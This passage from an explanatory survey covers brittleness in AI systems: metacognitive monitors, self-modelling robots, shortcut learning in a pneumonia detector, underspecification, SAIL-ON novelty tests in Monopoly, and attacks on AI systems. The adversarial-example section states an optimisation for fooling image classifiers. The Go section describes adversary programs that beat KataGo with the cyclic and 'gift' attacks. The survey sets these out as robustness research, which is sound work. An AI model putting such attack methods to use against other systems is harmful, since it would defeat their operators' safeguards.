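Anderson and colleagues also tested the loop in Bolo, a computer game in which players drive tanks and capture small forts called pillboxes. They describe a tank that repeatedly found the nearest pillbox and drove over it to capture it. This plan worked until the researchers added armoured pillboxes, which shoot at tanks and block their path. The original program kept driving the tank at these pillboxes until they destroyed it, then did the same with each replacement tank.

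The monitored program had an expectation that moving would not destroy the tank. When that expectation failed, it went through these steps:

1. It classified the problem as a probable error in its plan.
2. It compared sensor readings from successful and failed captures, and found that the pillboxes' armour levels differed.
3. It searched for an action that would lower the armour, but had no record of one. It therefore tried actions whose effect on armour was unknown, starting with those that Haidarian and colleagues say a rule of thumb ranked as most promising.
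4. It found that firing lowered the armour, and added firing to its plan.

From then on, the tank shot at an armoured pillbox until its armour reached zero, then drove over it.

This is stronger evidence than the dialogue examples, because the designers had not given the program the solution. But they had given it a sensor reading for armour, an action for firing, and a procedure for finding actions that change a sensor reading. Without the armour reading, the comparison in step 2 would have found nothing. The published descriptions don't include how many tanks the program lost before it found the answer, how often it succeeded, or how it coped with other changes to the game.

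The tank also had to fail before it could improve, which is acceptable in a game that provides a new tank after each failure. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) instead describes agents that assess their own competence and use that assessment to choose what to do in an unfamiliar situation. An accurate assessment could prevent the first failure, but the agent must judge its chances before seeing the result.

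### The general module

The group claimed more broadly that one module could make many different systems less brittle. Perlis and Cox (2012), in *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, the final report on a project funded by the US Air Force, state that the loop improved a reinforcement learner, a dialogue agent, a tank game, a robot navigation system and a commonsense reasoner. They also report that the team attached a prototype of the general module to search-and-rescue robots, real and simulated rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system.

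In simulated search-and-rescue robots, for example, an increase in collisions violated an expectation, so the monitor adjusted the robot's speed, its distance from obstacles and the time it spent planning a route.

The group built the simulated Mars rover to test the module on a more complicated system than the grid learner. According to Schmill and colleagues, the rover had seven actions and a total of eight sensors and state variables, and the researchers could block its route or make a sensor misbehave. By 2012 the team had software to score the rover's progress towards its goals. But neither Schmill and colleagues nor Perlis and Cox report scores for the rover with and without the module, so the claim of a general improvement has much less numerical support than the Q-learning result.

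Some of the group's later work measured detection separately. In *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, Paisner, Perlis and Cox used a program that plans package deliveries by truck and plane. They generated 500 normal plans, then up to 100 more after removing one of the planner's actions, such as unloading a plane, to create an anomaly.

Their detector counted facts of each kind at every step, such as how many packages were inside trucks, and measured how far recent counts differed from early ones. An older version raised an alarm if any difference exceeded a threshold a person had chosen. The new version grouped similar patterns of differences and set its own threshold from the most extreme group in the normal data.

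Paisner and colleagues scored the detectors with F1, a measure that combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. The new detector scored slightly lower than the best hand-picked threshold. But someone had to know which data were anomalous to pick that threshold, and a system facing an unforeseen change wouldn't know that. The new detector also put truck problems and plane problems into separate groups, which could help a system choose a response.

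The researchers kept only the cases in which the planner still found a plan. The detector was therefore finding unusual behaviour, which does not always mean worse performance. The researchers did not test a repair.

Results from this field are also hard to combine. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 systems that record their own processing. They found promising results but a persistent lack of shared standards and benchmarks. Many designers had also taken ideas straight from human psychology instead of building on earlier systems, so they repeatedly reinvented the same methods.

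### Robots that model their bodies

Nolte and colleagues don't count a robot's model of its own body as metacognition, because it represents the robot's body and not its reasoning. Such models are still a good way to test whether information about itself helps a system recover, because a researcher can remove part of a robot's leg and measure how well it walks before and after it adapts.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It moved, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models of its body that could explain the readings.

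To choose among the models, the robot searched for a movement whose predicted results differed between them. Suppose one model has a complete front leg and another is missing the lower half of that leg. Lifting a back leg might tilt both models equally, but pushing down with the front leg would tilt only the model with the complete leg, so the second movement provides much more information. After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to work out a way of walking in simulation, then tried it on its real body.

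When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and produced a different gait, without a stored plan for that damage. Choosing movements for which the candidate models' predictions differed also produced better models than choosing movements at random. But the method depends on finding an accurate model, which becomes harder as a robot gains parts because the number of possible bodies grows rapidly.

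In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) had a six-legged robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot went into use, a computer simulated its undamaged body and searched for many different ways to walk. It classified each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait of each type. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds.

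After damage, the robot tried the most promising gait on the map and measured its actual speed. If the gait was much slower than predicted, the program also lowered its estimates for similar gaits. Poor results from a gait that relied heavily on a broken leg would thus lower the estimates for others that used the same leg. The robot then tried the gait with the best combination of predicted speed and uncertainty, and stopped once it had found one at least 90% as fast as the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

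The robot adapted to five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs, in less than two minutes. Testing every gait on the map at five seconds per trial would have taken about 18 hours. The same method let a robotic arm adapt when the researchers disabled or altered its joints in 14 ways.

These results support part of the argument for the metacognitive loop. The six-legged robot needed a measure of its own performance and a prediction to compare it with, but it didn't have to identify the damage. But its repair was far more specialised than asking for help or moving at random, because it relied on thousands of alternative gaits that a computer had prepared for that particular body and task. If the damage had left no usable gait on the map, more trials would not have helped.

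Later robots learned more detailed models of themselves. In *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines*, Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) recorded about 1,000 random movements of a robotic arm and trained a neural network to predict their results. With this model, the arm succeeded in every attempt at a pick-and-place task when it could correct its position along the way, and in 44% of attempts when it relied on the model alone. After the researchers replaced one of its parts with a deformed one, the arm detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

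Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, used cameras to teach a robot arm a model of which points in space its body would occupy in any position. The model was accurate to about 1% of the space the arm worked in, and helped the arm detect, locate and recover from damage. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced the equipment needed. Their robots learned models of themselves from brief video of their own movements, and used the models to plan movements, detect abnormalities and recover from damage.

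A body model can make recovery more precise because a robot can test many movements in simulation without risking another fall. But it can lead to the wrong diagnosis when the cause lies outside the body. A robot on ice might slip much like one with a weak leg, and a program that can revise only its body model would have to model the slip as an injury. The six-legged robot's method has an advantage here because it selects gaits by how well they work, without assuming why the old one failed.

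## Brittleness in neural networks and what changes to training achieved, 2013 to 2026

Software that reads X-rays often gets no signal that it has started to make mistakes, whereas a walking robot can measure its own speed after being damaged. How well the software copes with a change therefore depends mostly on what it learned beforehand. Since the early 2010s, most such programs have been neural networks, which contain many layers of adjustable weights.

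A network learns its rules from examples, so it doesn't depend on what a rule-writer thought of. But many rules usually fit the same examples, and only some of them still work when circumstances change.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. It could learn to answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and be right 95% of the time. It could also learn the animals' shapes, which are harder to make out, and be right 90% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so it favours the background rule. If someone then swaps the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule's accuracy falls to 5% while the shape rule's stays at 90%.

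Using both clues would not solve the problem. If they err independently, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right when they conflict, so the most accurate combination always follows the background and also scores 95%. The network has made no statistical mistake in learning the wrong rule, because that rule fits the photographs best.

Grass is a *shortcut* here, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks came from relying on shortcuts. Networks failed to recognise cows on beaches, labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

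The usual test does not reveal a shortcut. Researchers normally split one collection of examples at random into training and test sets, so 95% of the test cows stand on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller.

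Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, although rats have poor colour vision.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut in medical data. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on new scans from both and others from a third system in Indiana.

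They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new scans from its two training systems combined and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Oddly, its AUC was lower on each training system's scans alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

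This is because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan had an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the test scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Given a random pair of scans, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks them correctly about 73% of the time and ties them about 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of about 0.86.

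To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the marker would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify it.

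The researchers then varied the shortcut's strength. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but its division between the two systems changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
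| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on the usual test and worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused the failure, although the Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on one hospital system's scans did significantly worse on the other system's scans, but not significantly worse on Indiana's.

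Training and using a network in a single hospital system would not remove the problem. In all 6,254 test scans, a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images themselves.

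A single institution's data can also differ from one collection to the next. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later.

In each case, the network would have given a doctor normal-looking scores for every patient and, like MYCIN in the cholera case, no warning.

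### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training favours the background rule for cows because it scores five points more than the shape rule. If both rules scored 95%, accuracy would not favour either, and chance could decide which one the network learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that score equally well on the usual test.

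Researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the starting weights. The networks correctly recognised an average of about 75.9% of new photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would not reliably have found the least brittle one.

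D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' results varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. Two networks had almost identical calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) on the familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. A hospital that checked a network's calibration only on its old cameras could therefore misjudge how far to trust the network's confidence on new ones.

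These differences between networks could help detect failures. On ordinary photographs from 113 categories, two of the 50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of the images on average. On ObjectNet, a test that shows objects from the same categories in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 50.9%. A monitor could detect such a rise without correct labels, but it would miss a shortcut that all the networks had learned, because they would all give the same wrong answer.

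### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that an attacker could make networks fail by changing an image in ways people could hardly see. They called the altered images *adversarial examples*.

To make one, they took an image *x* that the network *f* classified correctly and picked a wrong label *l*. They then searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce that label:

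minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel staying within its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered photographs as ostriches.

Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

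A simple classifier shows why the direction of a change matters so much. If it multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, changing every pixel by 0.02 in the harmful direction moves the total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.57. If each change goes in a random direction, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.056. The harmful change has 28 times the effect of a typical random one, and that ratio grows with the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it is not peculiar to networks with many layers.

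Adversarial examples also carried over from one network to another. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests, a network with two hidden layers misclassified 48% of the examples made for a linear classifier. It misclassified 5% of images altered with random noise about twice as large as the adversarial changes. Some examples also worked against networks trained on a completely separate set of images. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an attack without access to the target network.

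More recent theory suggests that the weakness is widespread. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that small changes, chosen to cause errors, can fool most networks of this type, which is a common design for image recognition.

### Altered Atari games

Learning from reward also leads to shortcuts. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes tests in Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. A reinforcement learner called A3C trained on the standard game, then played altered versions without further training, including one with a wall in the middle. It struggled to adapt, even though the researchers counted only the best two of its five training runs. Their own program did better on every altered version. It had learned how the game's objects affect one another and used this knowledge to plan how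 to hit bricks with the ball.

A lower score on an altered game is ambiguous, because the new version may be harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that made games easier or left their difficulty about the same. They altered values in the memory of Atari games to produce HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations. In one, the cars stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road. In another, the shields in Space Invaders move sideways by one to three pixels.

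In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so a learner can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In an altered version, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The ball behaves as before, but learners that relied on the opponent's paddle do worse. A standard method for showing which parts of the screen matter to a network would not have exposed this shortcut, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would also expect for a learner that followed the ball.

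About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Their scores rose in 13 of the games, fell slightly in one and fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA's scores fell by more than half in ten of the 15 games, although it was the least affected of the standard learners.

That figure overstates how often learners fail, because the researchers picked games in which most learners did badly after the change. On a broader set of variations, every learner's average score still fell substantially, though IMPALA's remained above the level of expert human players. The comparison was also uneven because people could learn from their mistakes during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the programs' policies were fixed.

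Programs given a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and colours, handled changes better than programs given raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-based programs. One type, which chose its moves with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to the way a game worked still caused large drops in score, so a program given the right objects didn't necessarily learn the right relations between them.

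A monitor like the one Anderson and colleagues attached to their grid learner could easily detect a drop in a game score, but repairing the policy would take much more training here. Each of these programs had trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, so retraining from scratch is a poor response to a shift of three pixels.

### Changing the training data

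To prevent brittleness, engineers can use *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. They may mirror a photograph, crop it, or change its brightness, so that the network is trained to give the same answer for every copy.

For the cows and camels, a useful alteration would be to cut out the animals and paste them onto random backgrounds. If a share q of the training photographs has random backgrounds, half of them grass and half sand, the background rule's score becomes

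0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q.

This falls below the shape rule's 90% once q exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%. The engineers only have to weaken the link between cows and grass until grass is a less reliable guide than shape.

Like defensive design, augmentation works only if somebody anticipates the change. If the cow photographs also came from a sharper camera, a network trained with new backgrounds could still use sharpness to identify cows. Szegedy and colleagues also objected in 2013 that the random distortions then in use were inefficient, because the distorted copies were very similar to one another and came from the same distribution throughout training.

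ImageNet-C, one of the benchmarks that D'Amour and colleagues used, tests how well a network classifies ordinary photographs after accidental damage, which it simulates with effects such as snow, blur and pixelation. A good score is convincing evidence that the network can handle unanticipated changes only if it did not train on the same effects. Otherwise, the score shows only that augmentation works against the changes its designers anticipated.

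Another approach is to collect more data, but quantity alone doesn't change which rule training favours. On ten times as many photographs with the same backgrounds, the background rule would still score 95% and the shape rule 90%. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that even very large and varied collections usually contained many shortcuts. More variety helps if it makes the shortcuts less reliable. The formula for augmentation also applies to new photographs with random backgrounds.

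D'Amour and colleagues' results give some idea of the possible gain. Besides the 50 networks trained on ImageNet alone, they tested 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on JFT-300M, a much bigger collection of images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test | ImageNet only | Larger network, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
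| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network improved by about 10 points on ordinary photographs, 26 points on ObjectNet and more than 40 on motion blur. It was clearly less brittle, but it still lost much of its accuracy on most of the altered images. The network was bigger and also had more training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the data. Scale did not remove underspecification either. Copies of the larger network differed little on ordinary photographs but up to twenty times as much on altered ones.

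### Learning from several domains

If the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals, a network can in principle learn which features are reliable across all of them. Researchers call each source a *domain* and use the term *domain generalisation* for methods meant to work on an unseen domain.

Suppose the cow and camel photographs come in equal numbers from two countries. Classifying by background is 99% accurate in one country and 91% in the other, while classifying by shape is 90% accurate in both. Ordinary training pools all the photographs, so it favours background, which averages 95%. A specialised method might penalise features whose reliability varies between countries. It would then favour shape, and avoid a collapse in accuracy in a third country where cows stand on sand.

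By 2020 researchers had published many such methods, often reporting better results than ordinary training. But the results were hard to compare because researchers had used different datasets, network designs and ways of choosing the final network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common benchmark called DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine training methods and three ways of choosing the final network. They found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well as the best specialised methods on all seven datasets.

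Researchers normally train many versions of a network with different settings and keep one. If they keep the version that does best on the supposedly unseen domain, they have used information that a hospital would not have before installing the software. Choosing by performance on the training domains avoids this, but can favour a network that relies on a shortcut those domains share. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method was incomplete unless it specified how to choose the final network.

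Their result showed that the specialised methods had yet to demonstrate an advantage over ordinary training on the pooled data. It did not show that learning from several domains was useless, since ordinary training also used the data from all of them. A method that penalises unreliable features needs domains that differ in how well those features predict the label. If cows stood on grass equally often in both countries, the method would not penalise the background rule.

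### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* replaces random alterations with the most harmful ones that a search can find. In its usual form, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

the average, over training examples, of max loss(x + r, y), where ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, *y* is the correct answer, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For each example, the procedure searches for the allowed change *r* that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example.

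Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits. It reduced the network's error rate on ordinary digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a basic method and about 1.3% for a stronger one. These figures don't measure resistance to new attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* noted that the search made this version too slow to be practical, and that no network had yet resisted adversarial changes while keeping the best accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues judged that later versions for image classifiers were somewhat effective but required a lot of computation.

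The formula protects only against the changes it allows. A network trained to withstand small changes to individual pixels has not been trained to handle new backgrounds or images from a new hospital. If the search misses harmful changes during training, a stronger attack can still fool the network.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go should suit adversarial training, because an attacker can only make legal moves and Go programs already train by playing against an opponent, usually themselves. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. The program KataGo trains a neural network on games against itself and uses the network to search through possible moves before choosing one.

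KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary play. The leading South Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat it by four and a half points in a game in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the match two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

Wang and colleagues had already found a way to beat KataGo without playing well. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. As the adversary improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

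An adversary program trained to beat the Go program KataGo first succeeded by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. After the researchers blocked this method, a new adversary learned the *cyclic attack*, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the new adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

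Yet the adversary lost to amateurs, who could easily see what it was doing. Human experts also learned the attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions containing the cyclic attack. For a more thorough defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Finally, they built a Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected this was why it misjudged large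 rings.

They then trained adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
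| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then finds that the rules forbid it to recapture.

The defences partly worked. After training on the hand-made positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, and each version from the nine rounds usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, provided it could search a little. More search also helped. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

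But the protection did not extend far beyond the attacks used in training. The adversaries defeated KataGo again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which made little difference to a human player. Finding a new attack often took much less computing than training the program it defeated. Training the separate adversary in the table took less than 5% as much computing as training the version it beat. During the nine rounds, however, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks KataGo could practise against.

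The transformer's losses showed that the weakness was not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never encounter positions that expose the flaws in those habits. A later experiment suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. In 2025 Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). The purely convolutional one still had a 70% probability of falling for the cyclic attack in a set of 24 recorded games. Perhaps large rings are so rare in human games that this network didn't learn to judge them either.

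Their other network, which alternated convolutional and transformer layers, had only a 24% probability of falling for the attack. This substantial improvement came from a change of design, without adversarial training. But the 24 games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also done well against old attacks. Their transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 positions per move, but lost 78% to a version adapted to it, even with far more search.

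KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning from every position, which gives the program an expectation it could check against what happens. This check helps little during a cyclic attack, because the estimate depends on the same faulty judgement of the ring. When the game ends, however, a loss after a confident prediction of victory is an anomaly in Anderson and Perlis's sense. The programs in these tests could not respond to it because their weights were fixed, so an attacker who found a winning trick could keep using it. Tseng and colleagues suggested letting a program update itself while its opponents are still learning how to beat it.

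## Agents tested on unannounced changes, 2019 to 2026

Some agents, unlike KataGo with its fixed weights, are built to adapt while in use. In 2019 DARPA, the agency behind the Grand Challenge race, launched the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to develop such agents.

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes how SAIL-ON had one group of researchers build the agents and another supply the changes. This avoided a weakness of the Maryland group's grid experiment, in which the same people built the monitors and chose the changes.

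### What counts as novelty

SAIL-ON defined a novel situation as one that violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of its environment, including other agents. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a simulator that introduces such situations into the board game Monopoly. Players buy properties and charge rent to opponents who land on them, and the last player with money wins. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses and hotels there, which raises the rent steeply.

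A novelty may not affect performance, in which case it is not a perturbation in Anderson and Perlis's sense. In Monopoly, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two properties in their colour group. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build on it without acquiring Park Place. If both turn lime green, the game plays the same, and a program only has to accept the new colour's name.

Other changes, such as adding dice in Monopoly, look minor but alter the best strategy. Connecticut Avenue is three squares past Oriental Avenue, in the same colour group, so a player on Oriental who rolls a three pays rent on both in a row. The chance of rolling a three is 5.6% with two dice, about 0.5% with three, and zero with four. Extra dice therefore make a colour group less profitable, while the four railroads still bring in substantial rent.

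A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, interactions, relations, environments, goals and events. The Monopoly evaluation used a simpler division. An *attribute* novelty changes a property's price, rent or colour. A *class* novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel. A *representation* novelty changes how the game is laid out, for example by scrambling the squares on the board.

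In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent plays a series of games. At some point the evaluators make one change without warning and leave it in place until the trial ends. The agent has to respond straight away and can't go offline to retrain.

The evaluators score detection and later performance separately. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent reports the change after it happens and has raised no false alarm before it. If the change comes after 50 normal games, even an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game fails about 40% of trials before the change occurs.

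### One hundred games of Monopoly

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their agent's results on this test in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three copies of a simple rule-based program. The evaluators kept the novelties secret from the agent's designers, even after the test.

The agent looked only one step ahead. For each possible move, it worked out the resulting state of the game and gave it a value:

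value = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly prospects

*Assets* are the agent's unmortgaged properties. *Short-term rent* is the agent's expected rent income over the next five turns minus its expected rent payments, given where each player is likely to land. *Long-term rent* is the same difference over five trips round the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on each property. The last term is an estimate of what the agent could earn by completing and developing its most promising colour group, halved for each property in the group that the agent doesn't yet own. The agent ruled out moves that risked bankruptcy, then chose the remaining move with the highest value.

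A deeper search would have needed a good model of the dice, the cards and three opponents, and the evaluators allowed at most three hours per game. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also decided against training a large neural network to judge positions, because they didn't know which version of the game it would face.

The formula contained few fixed numbers. The agent could update the rents, the size of each colour group and the odds of each dice roll. It read some of these values from the state of the game and inferred others from results, such as how much money it received when it sold a property. For the dice, it combined its earlier estimate with the rolls it observed. If the earlier estimate counted as ten rolls of each face, and a six then came up 30 times in 60 rolls, the estimated chance of a six would rise from one in six to one in three.

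Suppose a colour group shrinks from three properties to two, and the agent owns one of them. Before the change, it lacked two properties, so it divided the group's potential rent by four. Now it lacks one and divides by two, so buying the other property looks more attractive without any retraining.

The results, with the best score that any rival team achieved, were as follows:

| Change | Correctly detected | Best rival | Games won | Best rival |
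|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
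| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

After hard changes to the representation, the agent won 81.6% of its games but correctly reported the change in only 32% of trials. Even if it won every game in the trials where it reported correctly, it must have won about 73% in the others, assuming each trial counts equally, which is close to its 76.5% on the standard board. Some of those other trials may have counted as detection failures because of an early false alarm, but the agent evidently did not need to report a change correctly to play well.

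This is probably because the formula takes each property's position and colour from the current game, so a scrambled board only gives it different numbers. That can only be an inference, since the designers never saw the changes. If it is right, the agent was robust in the engineering sense and had little to recover from.

Hard class novelties had the opposite effect. The agent correctly reported 48% of them but won only 28.9% of its games, not much more than the 25% that each of four equal players would win. Even if all its wins came in trials with a correct report, it would have won only about 60% of the games in those trials. Some reports may have come late, but detection did not restore the agent's usual performance.

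The formula had terms for rent, mortgages and colour groups, but presumably none for a new kind of property or action. Updating the existing numbers can't add a missing term, a limit Samuel's checkers program also had. No rival team had won more than 63.6% of games on the standard board, but one won 43.2% after these changes, so the best player of the normal game was not the best after every change.

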